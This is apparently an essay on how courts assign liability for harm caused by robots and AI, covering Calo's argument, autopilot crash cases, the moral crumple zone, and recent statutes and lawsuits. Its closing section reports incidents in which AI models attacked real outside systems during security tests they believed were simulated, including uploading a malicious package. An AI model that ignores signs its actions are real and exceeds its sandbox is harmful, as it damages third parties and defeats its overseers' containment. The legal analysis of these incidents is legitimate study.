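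Even a large and reliable effect would not fully support Calo's argument. The students read a metaphor about crime and then gave opinions about crime. A judge who calls a witness robotic is using a metaphor about the witness, so the experiment suggests at most that the judge, or a later reader, may think differently about the witness. For the metaphor to change how judges see robots, it would have to affect views of the thing used for comparison. The experiments did not test for that effect, which would be like reading that crime is a beast and then changing one's views on how to deal with dangerous animals.

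Calo's better version of the argument is that judges use the metaphor because they already believe robots only follow instructions, and that they will bring this belief to cases about real robots. That is possible, but figures of speech are unreliable evidence of belief. A vet can call a greedy brother a pig without holding mistaken views about pigs. Calo also does not identify a judge who called a person a robot and later misjudged a real one for that reason.

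Calo is fairly cautious about this. He accepts that judges may talk about robots in one way and decide robot cases in another, and he writes in the Harvard article that many judges have probably not thought much about the technology. He advises lawyers in robot cases to spend some time explaining how present machines differ from the robots a judge may have in mind. That seems worth doing even if the metaphors don't influence anyone, because a judge who has never thought about robots needs the explanation too.

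Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a professor of robotics, have the opposite worry. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, a chapter in a 2016 book that Calo co-edited, they warn against the "Android Fallacy", the idea that robots are just like people. They fear that courts will treat a machine differently merely because it has a face or a voice, and they want judges to regard robots as programmable tools. The judges in this section avoided that fallacy, because they called people robots on the assumption that robots lack something people have.

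The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a tool can surprise its makers. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash did something nobody had planned, and a court could say so without treating them as people. The disagreement is over how far judges should revise their view of robots. In his summary for the University of Miami School of Law, Calo wanted to rid judges of the idea that robots are incapable of "spontaneity or other, human-like qualities". Engineers can demonstrate spontaneity in a courtroom, in the sense of unplanned behaviour. But "human-like qualities" is a much looser phrase, and a judge who took it literally could make the error that Richards and Smart describe.

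## What the cases suggest about liability for AI

When a robot did harm, courts mostly treated it as a mindless machine and held a human responsible, according to Stanford CIS's *A Brief History of Robot Law*, a short notice about Calo's study. Calo expects holding a human responsible to become harder as machines do more things that nobody planned. He illustrates the courts' approach with two aircraft cases, but he describes one of them inaccurately.

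### Two crashes on autopilot

On the morning of 18 July 1947, an army "Black Widow" fighter on autopilot hit a small Aeronca Cub over Wauseon, Ohio. The collision killed Walter Hyde, who owned and was flying the Cub, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. Their families' representatives sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim against the government for its employees' negligence. The army pilot said he had looked in all directions every 15 seconds and had never seen the Cub. He learned what had damaged his plane only after he returned to base.

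In *Brouse v. United States*, Freed (1949) held the government liable for a collision involving a fighter plane. He wrote that those in charge of a plane "under robot control" have an unavoidable duty to keep a constant lookout, especially on an established airway, and that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. The fighter was flying at 220 miles an hour and covered nearly a mile between looks.

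Calo told Popular Science that the case depended on whether the autopilot absolved the pilot. But in Judge Freed's account, the pilot's defence was that he *had* kept a lookout, and Freed could reject that without any theory of robots. Vladeck (2014) explains in *Machines Without Principals* that an autopilot holds a course against wind and currents but generally takes no account of other traffic, so pilots have to watch for it themselves. If anything, Freed's language made the machine sound more human than it was. He called the fighter "totally oblivious" to the danger and "wholly unmindful of its duty", though he presumably did not mean this literally.

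The second case, *Ferguson v. Bombardier Services Corp.* (2007), arose from the crash of a Florida Army National Guard plane in Georgia in March 2001, which killed all 21 people on board. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2007), the plaintiffs argued that the plane's autopilot had wrongly gone into a "torque limiting mode" and should have had an indicator to warn the pilot. Calo writes that the court avoided the question of the autopilot's responsibility by holding an airline liable for loading the plane improperly, although the autopilot was the more obvious cause of the crash. However, no airline was involved, and the lawsuit was about whether the autopilot was defective.

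The defence blamed the way the plane was loaded. Vladeck reports that the court found this explanation equally credible and consistent with the flight data recorder, and that the claim against the autopilot's manufacturer failed. The plaintiffs could not prove that the autopilot was at fault, and the court did not make an airline pay instead. A military board had also blamed the crew for loading the plane badly. The Aviation Safety Network adds that the plane was already unbalanced and in an area of strong turbulence when the pilot went to the toilet, which apparently shifted its weight. In Stanford CIS's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars*, Calo describes the case differently again, saying that the victims' survivors sued the pilot, although the pilot had died with everyone else.

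Without *Ferguson*, there is less evidence that courts insist on finding a human who made a mistake. *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), which Vladeck also discusses, is evidence against that claim. A passenger was injured when an airliner suddenly descended, and one theory was that the autopilot was faulty. The California appeals court applied *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, so the passenger did not have to identify anyone who had made a mistake. The airline could rebut the inference by showing that the autopilot did not cause the descent or that the cause was unpreventable.

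### The moral crumple zone

Calo worries that if courts always look for a human to blame, companies will have a reason to supply one. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

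In Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Tim Hwang looked for the origins of this pattern in the history of autopilot and cruise control. They observed that the law continued to focus on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. They thought driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis, but wanted the debate to focus more on designers and engineers.

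Neither aircraft case is a clear example of a moral crumple zone. The pilot in *Brouse* could have kept a better lookout, and the crew in *Ferguson* were responsible for loading their own plane. A better example would be someone who has watched a nearly faultless machine for six hours and then has two seconds to take over. Applying Freed's duty of constant lookout to that person would demand more attention than most people can sustain.

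### When nobody intended or expected the harm

Calo's main argument is about emergent, or unanticipated, behaviour. He considers criminal law and civil law separately.

Most crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind. If someone programs or steers a robot to commit a crime, a prosecutor can rely on that person's intention. If the robot does something nobody anticipated, no one intended the crime. Calo's examples include a Microsoft chatbot that began producing hate speech on Twitter, and another bot whose apparent threat against a fashion show led the Amsterdam police to investigate. A prosecutor might argue that the company was reckless, but Calo expects companies to reply that they would not have released the software if they had been substantially certain of the outcome. That leaves negligence, which courts generally dislike as a basis for criminal guilt. Calo cites *Elonis v. United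 States* (2015), a criminal case in which the Supreme Court rejected a negligence standard.

The step about recklessness is the weakest. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk, even if they aren't certain of the result. A company whose own testers had warned that its chatbot might threaten people could not defend itself by saying that it had only thought this likely. Calo is right about a developer who had no idea of the risk, but criminal law usually spares such people whether or not a computer is involved, and Calo himself sees good reasons for that.

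Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, does not always require intent or even carelessness. But Calo says that a defendant must at least have been able to foresee the *category* of harm.

Calo's example is *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954). A mink farmer in Washington State complained that a mill company's blasting nearby had frightened the adult minks into eating their young. Blasting is so dangerous that the law imposes strict liability, which means the blaster pays for the damage even after taking every care. The company still won because the court held that this was not the sort of danger people expect from explosives.

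*Foster* limits the kinds of harm that strict liability for explosives covers, and surprise matters less to the decision than it seems. The farmer had told the company what its blasting was doing to the minks, and the trial court held the company liable for the losses after that warning. The state's Supreme Court reversed, even though the company knew about the harm by then. The decision does not establish that a defendant escapes liability for negligence whenever a machine does something unexpected.

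Calo then imagines a car programmed to experiment with energy efficiency. It starts itself in the garage to recharge its battery, and its owner dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. Calo thinks courts might struggle with this case, though they would readily hold a manufacturer liable for a car that failed to stop at a stop sign.

The outcome would depend heavily on how a court described the harm. Hardly anyone would foresee a car developing a new charging routine that kills its owner. But people have known for a century that an engine running in a closed garage can kill, and anyone who builds a car that can start its own engine ought to think of that. Since Calo's version of the rule requires only a foreseeable category of harm, the owner's family would have a good argument. A stronger example would need a harm as unfamiliar as the one in *Foster*.

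### Claims about defective products

The family could also argue that the car was defective. Vladeck discusses this kind of claim using *Arnold v. Reuther* (1957), in which a car hit a woman who had hurried into a New Orleans street without looking. The Louisiana court excused the driver because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a fraction of a second to react. The judges were thinking of a machine that reacts faster than a person, so Vladeck expects courts to hold a driverless car to a higher standard than a human driver.

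He then supposes that a driverless car hit her. In the first version, the car could detect her from 15 feet away, and the industry standard requires a car to avoid anything it detects within 12 feet. She probably wins, because the car should have stopped. In the second version, the car detects her at 12 feet and the standard is 15. Most or perhaps all driverless cars would have hit her, so her claim is much harder. In states that use a risk-utility test, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the accident at an acceptable cost. She would probably need an engineer and an economist as expert witnesses, whom few accident victims can easily afford.

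Product law can sometimes deal with failures that nobody can explain. Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints about cars that accelerated on their own, and Vladeck reports that engineers could not find a specific defect. An Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million, apparently because it thought the car was a more likely cause than the driver. Toyota then took steps to settle about 400 other injury cases. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey 2019) recommends a similar approach for robot accidents. It works best when a failure recurs in a pattern, and would be less help to the first person a machine injures in a new way.

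Developers also have a defence even when the machine's behaviour can be explained. Under the doctrine of *superseding cause*, an unforeseeable later event can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the Texas Law Review, warns that this could protect AI developers, because an AI system's behaviour depends partly on what happens to it after they release it. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, for example, Tesla quickly pointed to the driver's negligence.

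### Calo's remedies and two replies

Calo's most practical suggestion is for the government to keep a body of robotics experts. They would advise federal and local officials, submit briefs to courts and train judges, as experts already do for forensic technology. He proposed a federal robotics commission like this in 2014. For criminal law, he has suggested a lesser offence of recklessness through an artificial agent, which could cover someone who knowingly released a risky system without intending the particular harm that followed.

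Expert help would be useful even if judges had no misconceptions about robots. The hard question in *Ferguson* was why a plane had crashed, and a judge with an up-to-date understanding of robots would have faced the same conflicting evidence. But advice to judges would not help a claimant who cannot afford an engineer, unless the government's experts also examined individual accidents.

Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks that humans will "always be in the loop". She wants the law to recognise that people and machines depend on each other, and to guide the design of automation in advance instead of reacting afterwards. Her view helpfully corrects Calo's picture of a machine acting with no human involved. Even the self-starting car had designers, and somebody decided that it could run its engine unsupervised, though their involvement does not prove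 that they were careless.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, replied to Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He doubts that a technology has essential qualities apart from how people use it. He agrees that unpredictable behaviour complicates liability, but he describes the task as dividing responsibility among the many people who may have contributed to a system. This seems a better description of most lawsuits, because a plaintiff usually has several possible defendants and has trouble proving which of them did something wrong.

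### The law of 2025 and 2026

California has partly dealt with Calo's concern by statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislators evidently did not assume that machines can do only what they are told, since there is no need to bar an implausible defense. But AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the company with the self-starting car could still argue that nobody could have expected this kind of harm.

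In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The product classification mattered because, as Vladeck notes, courts have generally regarded software as a service, which makes product claims harder to bring. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

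The programmed-machine view had little to do with that ruling. The judge had to separate the app's design from the words it produced, which did not require deciding whether a chatbot can depart from its instructions. That distinction could become hard to apply in later cases. If a chatbot produces a harmful statement that nobody wrote or anticipated, the company will argue that the statement is expression rather than the design failure the plaintiff alleges.

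The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages came to about $243 million.

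This case is a better test of the moral crumple zone than either aircraft case. McGee took most of the blame, but he had some real control and had stopped watching the road, and Tesla could not shift all the blame to him. The pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025) covers expert opinions about alleged defects in the car's driver monitoring and in the limits on where Autopilot would operate, as well as Tesla's statements about the car. People at Tesla had made all of these choices, and the jury could hold Tesla responsible for them whether it saw Autopilot as a simple program or as something more independent.

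Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the appeals court in July to throw out the verdict, according to its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" and to the size of the punitive damages, and neither objection depends on what a robot is.

The proposal closest to Calo's concern is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. That would make it much easier for victims to recover when they cannot show that anyone intended what a model did. The proposal also contradicts the programmed-machine view, since its drafters expect models to do things that their developers did not intend. But it is only a draft,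 and even if it passed, a court would still have to decide whether the model had caused the harm.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Some incidents in 2026 resemble Calo's hypothetical cases more closely than any of the real cases he studied. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

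Suppose a company sues Anthropic for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage after a model entered the company's system. No court has ruled on these facts.

If the court regards the model as a tool, the claim is fairly ordinary. Somebody ran a hacking tool on a machine that was connected to the internet by mistake. The company would argue that a careful operator checks the connection first, as a careful shooting range checks what is behind its targets. It would not need to prove anything about the model's reasoning.

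The court could also treat the model as an extension of its operator, as the Norfolk court treated the salvage robot. The break-in would then count as Anthropic's own act, which helps show who did it but would not establish criminal intent. The staff meant to attack imaginary systems, and a person who fires at what looks like a dummy does not intend to shoot a human being. The boy in *Frye v. Baskin* likewise gave the directions but did not want the crash. A prosecutor would have trouble proving an intentional break-in, and would probably need evidence that somebody knew about the open connection and carried on.

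Calo's approach focuses on how the models responded to the evidence they had. They continued despite signs that the systems were real, and the staff may well not have expected that. The upload to a public repository may also have surprised the staff. This approach gives Anthropic its best defence, because the company can argue that it did not foresee the decisions that led to the harm.

The defence would probably fail if the court asked only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Unauthorised access to other people's computers is the obvious danger of telling a capable model to break into computers, and preventing it is a large part of why such tests are run in isolation. Anthropic would not have had to predict which company's computers a model would enter or how. If the lawsuit were in California and AB 316 applied, Anthropic also could not argue that the model had acted autonomously.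 The company whose computers were entered might still lose, since many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

The case would be harder without the misconfiguration. If a model escaped from a well-built and properly isolated test, the hacked company could not point to an obvious mistake. It would have to show that the precautions were inadequate or rely on a rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act. Foreseeability would become less of an obstacle with each new incident, however. CNN's August 2026 article *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Anthropic was not the only developer with this problem. Any developer who now runs such a test has been warned, and the harm, unlike the one the mill company faced in *Foster*, would plainly be among the usual risks of the activity.

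The person most likely to become a moral crumple zone here is the engineer who set up the network connection. Blaming the engineer would be partly fair if the error was careless. But the models also had evidence that they were attacking real systems, and the engineer did not decide how they would respond to it. A court that considered only the configuration error would overlook the training and testing decisions that made the error so dangerous.
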